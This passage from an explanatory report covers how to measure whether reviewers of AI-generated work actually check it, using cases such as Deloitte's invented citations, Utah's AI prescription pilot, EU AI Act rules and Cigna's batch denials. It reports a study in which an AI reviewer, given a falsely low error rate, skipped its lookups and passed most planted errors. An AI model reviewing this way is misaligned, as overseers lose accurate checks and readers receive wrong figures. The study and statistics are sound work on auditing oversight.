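| KPMG's report on AI agents, 2025 | GPTZero | 40 of 45 citations misleading, partly invented or too vague to verify (89%) |

These percentages don't show which publishers review best, because each group counted different faults. GPTZero benefits from publicity about AI errors, but the organisations' complaints support its criticism of KPMG's report. The cases also don't show how often review fails, because invented references that reviewers remove before publication don't become news.

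### Why checking can take longer than writing

People in industry told a panel discussion at a New Zealand university that someone with little knowledge of a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and that an expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. Tate and Yang describe these comments in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*.

Tate and Yang say that the person who wrote a draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer did the rest, but now the reviewer does more than 80%. Sometimes reviewers have to "let it go" because they can't keep up. If they burn out and leave, less experienced colleagues may replace them and approve AI-generated text more readily. These figures come from a comment article and are estimates rather than measured times, but they suggest why a company with a review policy can still publish obvious errors.

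If it takes five minutes to find a source and confirm its author, title and date, checking Deloitte's 140 references takes nearly 12 hours. If it takes another 20 minutes to read each cited passage and decide whether it supports the claim, the total is about 58 hours.

The longer check can find errors that the shorter one can't. The Deloitte report cited one real article under the wrong title. In its enquiry, the newspaper also objected that the article argued against the position Deloitte had used it to support. Deloitte disagreed, and correcting the title could not settle the question. Deloitte's first list of corrections replaced all six citations of the invented book with the same real chapter, without page numbers. A reviewer would have to read that chapter to know whether it supports all six claims.

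A reviewer who doesn't have 12 hours can still learn a lot from a random sample. A random sample of 20 of the 140 entries would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 22 that the department's checker couldn't find. At five minutes per entry, looking them up would have taken an hour and 40 minutes. One invented source in the sample would have been reason enough to delay the report and check the rest.

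### What complaints can show

An organisation that instead measures quality by the number of complaints it receives will count only the errors that readers notice and report. What readers notice depends on what they already know. Rudge recognised the invented law book because he knew the professor's work. The report also cited a software-engineering paper that the department's checker couldn't find, but that paper was not among the four works in the newspaper's first enquiry. A reader who knows welfare law may not know which software papers exist.

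The number of complaints also depends on how many people read the document. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a particular error and reporting it. With 20 readers, the chance that anyone reports it is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 5,000 readers, it is about 99%. A document with ten such errors and only 20 readers would receive no complaints 82% of the time. A low number of complaints about an internal report is therefore very weak evidence that it contains few errors.

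Complaints also arrive late. The problems in the reading list became public within days, but KPMG's report stayed up for about eight months. Counting only the complaints received in the first month would have suggested that KPMG's reviewers had missed nothing.

Complaints can increase even if reviewers haven't become worse. After a newspaper reports one invented source, more people look for others and may find errors that were there from the start.

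Even so, one confirmed complaint can be strong evidence about how a gate works. Looking up a title takes minutes, so if an invented book gets through, reviewers probably looked up only some of the references, or none. The organisation should check every reference instead of correcting only the ones in the complaint. In its first reply, Deloitte corrected the four works the newspaper had asked about. Its fuller review then found more errors.

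### Estimating the remaining errors from two reviewers

Two people who check the same document separately can give a better estimate. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 of the errors are the same. The first reviewer caught 6 of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

**estimated total = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ errors both found = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20**

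Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both reviewers check the whole of the same version.
- Neither knows what the other found.
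- Everything they count is a real error under the same review standard.
- An error that one reviewer catches is no easier for the other to catch than the rest.

The last assumption is usually false, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose a report contains 20 obvious errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 20 subtle ones, which each has a 20% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer would find 20 errors, and both would find 13.6 of the same ones. The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 13.6, or about 29, when the true total is 40. The reviewers would think about 3 errors remained, when there would be nearly 14.

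A shared blind spot has an even larger effect. Suppose the document in the example with 12, 10 and 6 also contains 10 claims that their cited sources don't support. If neither reviewer opens the sources, their results don't change and the estimate is still 20, but the document contains 30 errors, and 14 remain after review instead of 4. The AI systems in Litvak's test had such a blind spot, since all of them missed the same seven omissions.

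Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If 3 of the first reviewer's 12 findings turn out not to be errors, and the second reviewer didn't flag any of those 3, the estimate falls from 20 to 9 × 10 ÷ 6 = 15. Someone should confirm the findings before doing the calculation. The estimate will also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on legal references and the other on statistics, because they will find few of the same errors even if each is thorough.

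With numbers this small, chance also affects the estimate. If the reviewers had both found the same 5 errors instead of 6, the estimate would be 24, and with 8 it would be 15. If they have no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The result is best treated as a rough minimum. If it suggests that many errors remain, the document needs more work, but a low estimate doesn't prove that it is ready to publish.

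The method can't be applied to Rudge's errors and the department's 46 entries. The department made its table after reading the newspaper's enquiry, so the two searches were not independent.

### Blind second review of passed items

The two-reviewer method estimates how many errors remain in one document. An organisation can estimate the rate at which errors get past a review gate over time by running a blind second review on a random sample of passed items, as in the earlier comparison of reviewers A and B.

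The sample has to be random because people tend to re-examine items that already look suspicious. The review is blind because someone who knows that a colleague approved an item may read it less carefully. Hiding the verdict isn't enough if the sample contains only items that passed, so the organisation should mix in some defective items that the first reviewers flagged, in uncorrected form.

Suppose reviewers pass 4,000 items in three months. The second reviewer checks a random sample of 200 and finds errors in 6, which someone else confirms. That is 3% of the sample, but the second reviewer will have missed some errors too. For example, Deloitte's report gave the wrong number for an ombudsman's report in five footnotes. The department's checker, who was looking for faults, flagged three and marked the other two as accurate.

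Reviewers can use the defective items mixed into the sample to correct for these misses. If the second reviewer flags 30 of the 40 defective items, the catch rate is 75%, and the corrected escaped-error rate is 3% ÷ 0.75 = 4%. About 160 of the 4,000 passed items would then contain an error. With only 6 errors in the sample, the number could plausibly be from about 75 to 340. It may be higher still, because the first reviewers had caught the errors in the 40 items, and these were probably easier to see than the ones that escaped.

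The organisation can now estimate how well the original review worked. If the first reviewers correctly flagged 240 defective items in the same three months, they caught about 60% of the total of 400.

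## A reviewer who corrected nothing: what a clean record can prove

Reviewers sometimes pass everything because there is nothing to catch. Lijo (2026) describes such a case in *Counting the Bandages*. One Anthropic AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote one-page financial briefs, and another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed them. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter that ended on 30 June 2026. The companies' filings were newer than the models' training data, so neither model could have memorised the figures.

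The reviewer had one tool, which displayed a single line of one company's accounts, and nine lookups covered every line behind a brief. Lijo gave it 20 briefs and did not tell it how often the drafter made mistakes. It looked up all nine lines for every brief and corrected nothing. This was correct, because a program that compared the figures with the filings found no errors in the 140 briefs that Haiku wrote for the study, including these 20.

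The flag rate would also have been zero if the reviewer had looked up nothing. Lijo could tell the difference because the tool logged every lookup and the program had the right answers. A manager with only an approval log can't tell, because it includes neither the lookups nor the right answers.

### The same reviewer with a false error rate

In another part of the study, Lijo planted one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period or another company, in 30% of 40 drafts. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer checked every draft and no wrong figure reached the finished briefs. When the instructions gave a rate of 3% for the same drafts, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure.

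That is nine of the 12 planted errors, so the reviewer caught three. If it changed no correct figures, its flag rate was 7.5%. Anyone who believed the 3% rate would have thought the reviewer was strict, even though it missed three-quarters of the errors.

The reviewer missed these errors because it didn't look at the lines that would have exposed them. Across three versions of this test, all 20 reviews that opened such a line corrected the wrong figure, and all 16 errors that escaped came from reviews that opened none. The third version repeated the 3% rate but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

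One independent researcher ran this study on one AI reviewer, and people may respond differently. The instructions told the reviewer exactly what its time and mistakes cost, which few human reviewers learn. Lijo fixed the hypotheses before the main run but did not file them with an outside registry.

### What 300 items without a flag rule out

Suppose a person reviews 300 drafts and flags none. Their true flag rate could still be above zero, since someone who flags 1 draft in 500 will get through 300 without a flag more than half the time. If the true flag rate is f, the chance of no flags in n drafts is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest flag rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

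**(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n**

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three, and it gives the upper limit with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30, because a surgeon who has never seen a complication may simply have done too few operations to see one.

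For 300 drafts, the limit on the flag rate is about 1%. The manager has to divide this by the catch rate to get a limit on the defect rate, because a reviewer who misses some errors flags fewer than there are. The table compares a catch rate of 90% with the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved on planted commands.

| Drafts with no flags | Flag rate is below | Defect rate is below, if the catch rate is 90% | Defect rate is below, if the catch rate is 13.6% |
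|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 21.7% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.33% | 2.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.73% |

With careful review, 300 drafts without a flag are good evidence that errors are rare. With review as poor as the testers', the same record is compatible with a defect rate of about 22 in 300. If nobody knows the catch rate, the record puts no limit on the defect rate, since a reviewer who misses every error would also flag nothing.

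### Comparing the two explanations

To judge whether the reviewer is more likely to be attentive or inattentive, the manager has to compare how probable the record would be in each case, because an upper limit doesn't show which is more likely.

Reviewer A, from the opening example, catches 80% of errors and flags 1% of sound drafts, so A should flag 2.58% of drafts when 2% are defective. If A stops paying attention, catches only 5% of errors and flags no sound drafts, the expected flag rate falls to 0.1%. The chance of no flags in 100 drafts is 0.9742¹⁰⁰, or 7.3%, if A is attentive, and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, if A isn't. A run of 100 drafts without a flag is therefore about 12 times as likely if A is inattentive.

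The odds that A has stopped looking aren't necessarily 12 to 1, because they also depend on how likely the manager thought this was before seeing the record. If the manager put the chance at 5%, 100 drafts without a flag should raise it to about 39%, and 200 should raise it to about 89%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information in this way, and warns that cautious upper limits can mislead people who use them in later calculations. A manager who has audited the AI system before should therefore use those results too, rather than treat the 7.3% in the table as an estimate of the defect rate.

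The 12 to 1 figure depends on the manager being right that 2% of drafts are defective and that an attentive A flags 1% of sound ones.

| Defect rate | Attentive reviewer's false-flag rate | Attentive reviewer's expected flag rate | Chance of no flags in 100 drafts if attentive | Support for inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2.58% | 7% | 12 to 1 |
| 2% | 0% | 1.6% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.08% | 34% | 2.9 to 1 |
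| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.13% | 88% | 1.1 to 1 |

In the last row, an attentive reviewer has almost nothing to flag and rarely raises a false alarm, so a record without flags provides almost no evidence. The record would need about 2,000 drafts without a flag, instead of 100, to favour inattention by 12 to 1. Lijo's 20 briefs contained no errors, and the reviewer made no false corrections. If that continued, no number of passed briefs would favour either explanation.

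The third row shows that even when errors are very rare, a reviewer who sometimes flags sound drafts leaves some evidence of reading them. If an organisation trains its reviewers to raise fewer false alarms, review will improve, but the flag rate will provide less evidence that they are reading the drafts.

### What planted errors add

Planted errors provide evidence about a reviewer's attention however few errors the ordinary drafts contain. If A is attentive and misses 20% of errors, the chance of missing two planted errors in a row is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If A is inattentive and catches only 5%, the chance is about 90%. Two missed errors therefore favour inattention by about 23 to 1, which is stronger evidence than 100 ordinary drafts without a flag.

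If a reviewer catches none of 20 planted errors, the same formula puts the catch rate below 14%. (The shortcut, 3 ÷ 20, gives 15%, which is slightly too high because the sample is small.) An attentive reviewer with an 80% catch rate would almost never miss all 20. A reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would miss them all about 5% of the time. The result therefore can't distinguish that reviewer from one who reads nothing, though for most organisations the difference hardly matters because neither is protecting anyone.

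A reviewer who catches all 20 has a catch rate above 86%, with 95% confidence. If that reviewer also flags none of 300 ordinary drafts, the defect rate is below about 0.99% ÷ 0.86, or 1.2%. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so we can guarantee only 90% confidence in the combined limit. The 1.2% limit is probably too cautious, since it assumes the worst about both quantities at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism builds up when people combine limits from the rule of three.

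A log of the reviewer's work is a useful supplement. In Lijo's study it was good evidence because the model corrected every wrong figure it looked up. People are less consistent, as the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment showed, so before relying on its own logs, an organisation has to find out how well they predict whether reviewers catch errors.

### When checking is no longer worth the time

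If the organisation has done all this and found that its reviewers are attentive and its drafts are nearly clean, it may reasonably ask whether it needs the review. Lijo models that decision using the time each outcome takes.

In the paper's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes. If a draft is defective, a reviewer who starts looking has roughly a 1 in 5 chance of finding the error in the first minute. If a share q of all drafts are defective, that minute saves about q × 590 ÷ 5, or 118q minutes. The minute is worth spending only if it saves more than a minute, so q must be above 1 ÷ 118, or 0.85%. In general:

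**break-even error rate = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an escaped error − cost of a repair)**

If q is below the break-even rate, the reviewer should not check at all. If q is above it, the reviewer should keep checking until another minute would save less than a minute. Each minute of checking saves less than the one before, because the reviewer is more likely to have found the error already. The best checking time is the average time to find an error multiplied by the natural logarithm of (q ÷ the break-even rate). Lijo takes this rule from Koopman's mid-century work on naval searches, which dealt with how long to look for something that may not be there.

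The table applies the rule to 10,000 drafts.

| Defect rate | Best checking time per draft | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 915 | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 115 | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15 | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0 | 50 |

As the AI system improves from a 10% to a 1% defect rate, the reviewer spends less time on each draft, but the same number of errors escape. Improvements reduce that number only once the defect rate falls below break-even. In the last row, the reviewer flags nothing because they have stopped looking, which is the right decision. A reviewer who flags nothing may therefore have stopped looking as a sensible response to fairly clean work.

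Reviewing drafts less closely because few errors are expected is sensible only if the reviewer knows the defect rate. If the true rate is above 8.5% and the reviewer believes it is a tenth of its true value, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors that get through outweigh the saving, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who instead believes the rate is ten times its true value wastes only about 7 minutes. When the defect rate is uncertain, a reviewer therefore loses less time by assuming that the AI system is worse than it probably is.

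The experiment supports part of the model. Lijo's instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 600, so a full check of nine lines took 27 minutes and was worth doing when the error rate was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of its reviews at 2%, and checked every line in all of its reviews at 10% or more. But in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, rather than checking gradually more as the rate rose. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, so a brief check would have saved a few minutes per draft when the error rate was close to 4.5%.

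The experiment did not test the prediction that the number of escaped errors stays the same as the AI improves. When the reviewer made all nine lookups, they found every planted error. In the model, a search can always miss something, which is more realistic for a long clinical note than for a page of nine figures.

### How many clean audits are enough

An organisation that wants to drop review has to show that its defect rate is below break-even. By the rule of three, the number of audits needed, all of them clean, is about 3 divided by the break-even rate. The exact number is 352 for a rate of 0.85%, and the 4.5% in Lijo's experiment would require about 67.

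Haiku's 140 clean briefs put its error rate below 2.1%, so Lijo concludes that the review could have been skipped at those stakes. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and Sonnet made no errors either.

The rule is simple and useful, but it assumes several things that often won't be true.

The figure of 352 clean audits assumes that an audit finds every error. Lijo's program could do this because it checked whether each figure matched the filing. If human auditors catch 80% of errors, the organisation needs about 440 clean audits. If it counts ordinary approvals as audits, and its reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, it needs about 2,600. Counting approvals as audits is the easiest mistake to make, because a team that has passed 352 drafts without a flag may think it has already met the requirement.

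A second AI model's agreement can't replace a proper audit, because the two models may make the same mistakes. *Who Should Verify?* (2026), a study of how to choose a reviewer for AI answers, found that the only way to learn how often two procedures made the same mistake was to check the answers they agreed on.

The audited drafts also have to be independent. Haiku's 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, a problem that Lijo acknowledges. If the model had misread one set, it might have made the same mistake in every brief on those companies. In the extreme case, where all the briefs from one set are right or wrong together, there are only 20 independent results, which show only that the error rate is below 14%. That would not justify skipping a review that breaks even at an error rate of 4.5%.

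The organisation must fix the number of audits in advance and count every error it finds. If it starts again from zero after each error, it will eventually get 352 clean drafts in a row from almost any system. An AI with a 1% defect rate, which is above break-even, would produce such a run after about 3,300 drafts on average. The organisation can continue after one error, but it then needs about 560 audits in total instead of 352.

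Good systems can also fail the test. An AI with half the break-even defect rate has only about a 22% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. An organisation that expects a few errors should plan a larger sample from the start.

The time lost to an error is the hardest number to know, and an average can mislead. If most escaped errors waste 600 minutes each but one rare kind wastes 60,000, the break-even rate for the rare kind is about 0.008%, and certifying that it occurs less often than that would take around 36,000 clean audits. In medicine or law, some errors are so harmful that no practical number of audits could justify ending review for them, though the organisation could still stop checking for minor faults.

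Finally, the model assumes that errors are as easy to find when they are rare as when they are common. The baggage-screening experiments suggest that people do worse when targets are rare. Lijo's study doesn't test this, because the drafts with a stated error rate of 2% contained no errors. If rare errors take human reviewers longer to find, the break-even rate is higher than it seems, and reviewing nearly clean drafts is worth even less. That is a reason to change the review, but it doesn't show that the drafts are safe.

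### Utah's schedule for AI prescription renewals

Utah is reducing human review of AI prescription renewals in steps. Since January 2026, the state has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Under the plan, doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that, doctors review 10% of cases, Fortune (2026) reports.

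If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, and would have caught any that existed, the error rate for that group would be below 1.2%. After 1,250 renewals, it would be below 0.24%. These would be respectable limits for low-risk medicines, but they apply only if the doctors find no errors. A schedule that counts completed reviews therefore also needs to limit how many errors the doctors may find.

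In the pilot's first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended and wanted more information about the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They may have asked out of caution rather than because they saw an error. A second doctor then looked at those renewals, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

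The 97% is less impressive than it seems. The second doctor reviewed the cases the first had not approved, so this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. To find out whether the first doctor had approved anything unsafe, someone would have to recheck a sample of the 91%. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started its own review with ten volunteer clinicians.

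The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report these agreement rates to the state every month. An agreement rate is 100% minus the flag rate, so it has the same weakness. A few planted requests that the AI should not have renewed, such as one for a patient with a new and dangerous drug interaction, would help the state interpret any rise in the agreement rate.

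Doctronic has also said that there were no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic, citing data published by a local news organisation, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 renewals between January and September. By the rule of three, no events in 600 renewals is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5%. Doctors were still checking the renewals when the state published the five-month results, so the record also can't show how the AI would do alone. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety.

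Some errors may be invisible to both the AI and the doctors. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine noted that nothing in the public documents shows that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. A doctor who judges a renewal only from the information the AI gathered could approve it for the same bad reason the AI did, and the approval would be recorded as clean in the audit.

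The state has since approved other pilots with similar steps. At one company, Nolla, a doctor checks acne prescriptions before release for the first 100 patients and after release for the next 400, then checks at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A hundred clean cases would put the error rate below 3%, which may well be acceptable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling. Two other companies need the regulator's written approval before they reduce human oversight, which is probably the better design because someone has to look at the results and decide.

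### Reducing review without ending it

A successful audit covers only one version of an AI system on one kind of work. If the supplier changes the model and nobody is checking, the organisation may first hear about it from a customer. Auditing a small random sample takes little work and reduces that risk. If the defect rate rises to 3%, a team that audits 50 drafts a week has a 95% chance of finding at least one error within two weeks, provided the auditor misses nothing. If the auditor catches only 80% of errors, the chance is still 91%. The team can then return to full review while it finds the cause.

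The sample doesn't have to be purely random. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies policies that use the AI's confidence in each decision to choose what to audit, to keep the final error rate below a target with as few audits as possible. The guarantees hold even if the AI's error rate changes over time, but they assume that the auditor corrects every error in the audited decisions. A tired auditor who missed errors would make the AI look more reliable than it is, and the policy could then send even fewer decisions for audit. Selective auditing therefore needs planted errors as much as full review does.

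Making checking cheaper may be better still. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that whether an AI tool is worth using depends on the cost of checking the work compared with the cost of producing it. The tool can pay for itself even with full review if someone can check a draft quickly, as when software copies fields from a form, but not if checking takes nearly as long as making the decision.

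In Lijo's model, cutting the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 1 lowers the break-even rate from 0.85% to 0.17%. At a 2% defect rate, the reviewer would then spend about 2.5 minutes on each draft instead of 4.3 and miss 17 errors in 10,000 drafts instead of 85. In the financial-brief experiment, the program that scored the reviewer's work could have compared every figure with the filings before release, leaving a person to check only the mismatches.

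## What the law accepts as human review

An organisation may have a legal reason to keep human review even if it finds that review is no longer worth the time. The European Union's AI Act requires publishers to label some AI-generated text, but Article 50(4) exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The Act also requires human oversight of some other AI systems.

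### Article 50(4): a label or a review

The labelling duty covers text that an organisation writes or alters with AI and publishes to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 give as examples a listed company's report to investors and a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council. The duty doesn't cover private correspondence, internal documents, advice to a client, or product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health. It therefore doesn't cover AI-drafted replies to patients.

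The exception for human review applies only to text. Deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic AI-generated images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic, need a label even if a person has approved them.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Developers whose AI systems were already on the market have until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output, but publishers have no grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

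Under the guidelines, a human review is a deliberate examination of the substance of a text, including fact-checking, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Spell-checking, automated review, a written editorial policy and quick approval without engaging with the text don't qualify. The Australian department's check of Deloitte's draft for broken links and wrong page numbers probably wouldn't have qualified either. The exception no longer applies if an AI system changes the substance of a text after the editor has signed it off.

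These requirements are demanding, but the exception depends on the review taking place, not on its results. An editor who checks the facts conscientiously but misses every error could still publish without a label.

### What publishers have to document

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) offers publishers a way to show that they comply. A working group chaired by Anja Bechmann drafted the part on labelling. The code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

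Media companies that already work under editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that includes at least two things:

- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
- an overview of the measures and staff that ensure adequate review before publication

Under the code, signatories do not have to document individual reviews. This spares small publishers a lot of paperwork, but it also lets a publisher comply without recording how many drafts its reviewers read, how long they took or what they flagged.

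The staffing overview could still help an authority that knows how much the publisher releases. If two reviewers each work 35 hours a week and the publisher releases 4,200 AI-generated articles a week, the reviewers have an average of one minute per article. No one could check the facts of a typical news article in a minute, so the authority would have good reason to ask for more evidence.

### Article 14: oversight of high-risk systems

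Article 14 of the same Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. This requirement is separate from the rule that lets publishers leave reviewed text unlabelled, so meeting one doesn't satisfy the other.

| | Article 50(4), on text | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Published text on matters of public interest | High-risk AI systems |
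| Who has the main duty | The organisation that uses AI to produce the text | The developer of the system |
| Is human involvement compulsory? | No, the publisher can label the text instead | Yes, people must be able to oversee the system effectively |
| When it applies | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

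Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires the system to come with whatever overseers need to stay aware of this tendency. But that awareness may not change how people check. Teaching experts in the EduPanel study knew the AI assistant could be wrong and still caught only 44% of the planted errors.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors each person catches.

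Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

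### The UK regulator's toolkit

UK data protection law restricts the use of automation alone to make significant decisions about people, so organisations have to know when human involvement is real. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what it expects in *Human review*, part of a toolkit for organisations that use AI.

The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers manageable caseloads and enough time, training and independence to challenge decisions. It also expects them to log each case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. Such a log leaves out errors that no reviewer noticed, as would a clinic's record of why AI-drafted replies were edited.

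The ICO also expects a written test plan that sets out the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error rate. The tests measure the AI system's performance, and they will overstate it if the testers miss errors. If the acceptable error rate is 2%, testers who catch 40% of errors would pass a system that is wrong in 4% of decisions, because they would record an error rate of only 1.6%.

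The ICO suggests testing reviewers through "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. This resembles the planted errors that airports use, but the ICO lists it only as an option to consider.

### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, published a paper in September 2025 on why oversight often fails. The paper does not interpret the law, but it identifies several assumptions that can easily go unnoticed in a written policy.

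A decision is in effect automated, even if a person makes the final choice, when that person accepts the system's output mainly because a system produced it. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) therefore advises organisations to treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A low flag rate in such an office may mean that advisers noticed errors but felt unable to act. Planting errors would show that these advisers were letting errors through, but someone would have to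 ask them to find out why.

Organisations may also wrongly assume that reviewers want to find errors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to people on welfare, many employees processed notices without proper review because targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals. They were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

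Explaining a system's recommendations may not help reviewers. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations harmed their choices more when they came with simple explanations. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also warns against relying on reviewers to make up for a poor system, or blaming them alone when it fails.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A US dispute raises the question of whether a doctor's signature is enough to show that the doctor reviewed a decision. Cigna, a large health insurer, processes some claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, cites former employees who said that the system flags claims where the treatment isn't one Cigna accepts for the diagnosis, and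 that company doctors then sign the denials in batches.

ProPublica reported from company documents that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They could deny a request without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said, as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

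At this stage, doctors review proposed denials, and refusing to sign one counts as flagging it. The reported figures include only signed denials, so outsiders can't calculate the flag rate without knowing how many the doctors refused to sign.

Cigna says PxDx is simple matching, not AI. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is even an "algorithm". Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company has also called the lawsuit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

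The EU's AI Act covers only AI systems, so whether PxDx is AI would matter under that law. The distinction has little bearing on whether the doctors reviewed the claims, because a doctor can approve a simple program's output without reading it as easily as an AI system's.

### The state of the lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

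In March 2025, the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

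The California court has not yet held a trial on whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims they signed. Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed schedule, the plaintiffs have until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent a wider group of patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

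Appeals are unlikely to show how many denials were wrong. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to about 600 appeals. If 5% of the denials were wrong and the patients affected were no more likely to appeal than others, they would appeal about 30 of the 15,000 wrong denials.

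### What review time can show

Review time can show that a reviewer didn't read something. At 240 words a minute, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds, which isn't enough time to read a medical file.

An average can hide large differences between items, since a doctor might sign most denials instantly and study a few. But the average still limits how many items could have received a proper review:

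**largest possible share of items that received at least a given time = average time ÷ that time**

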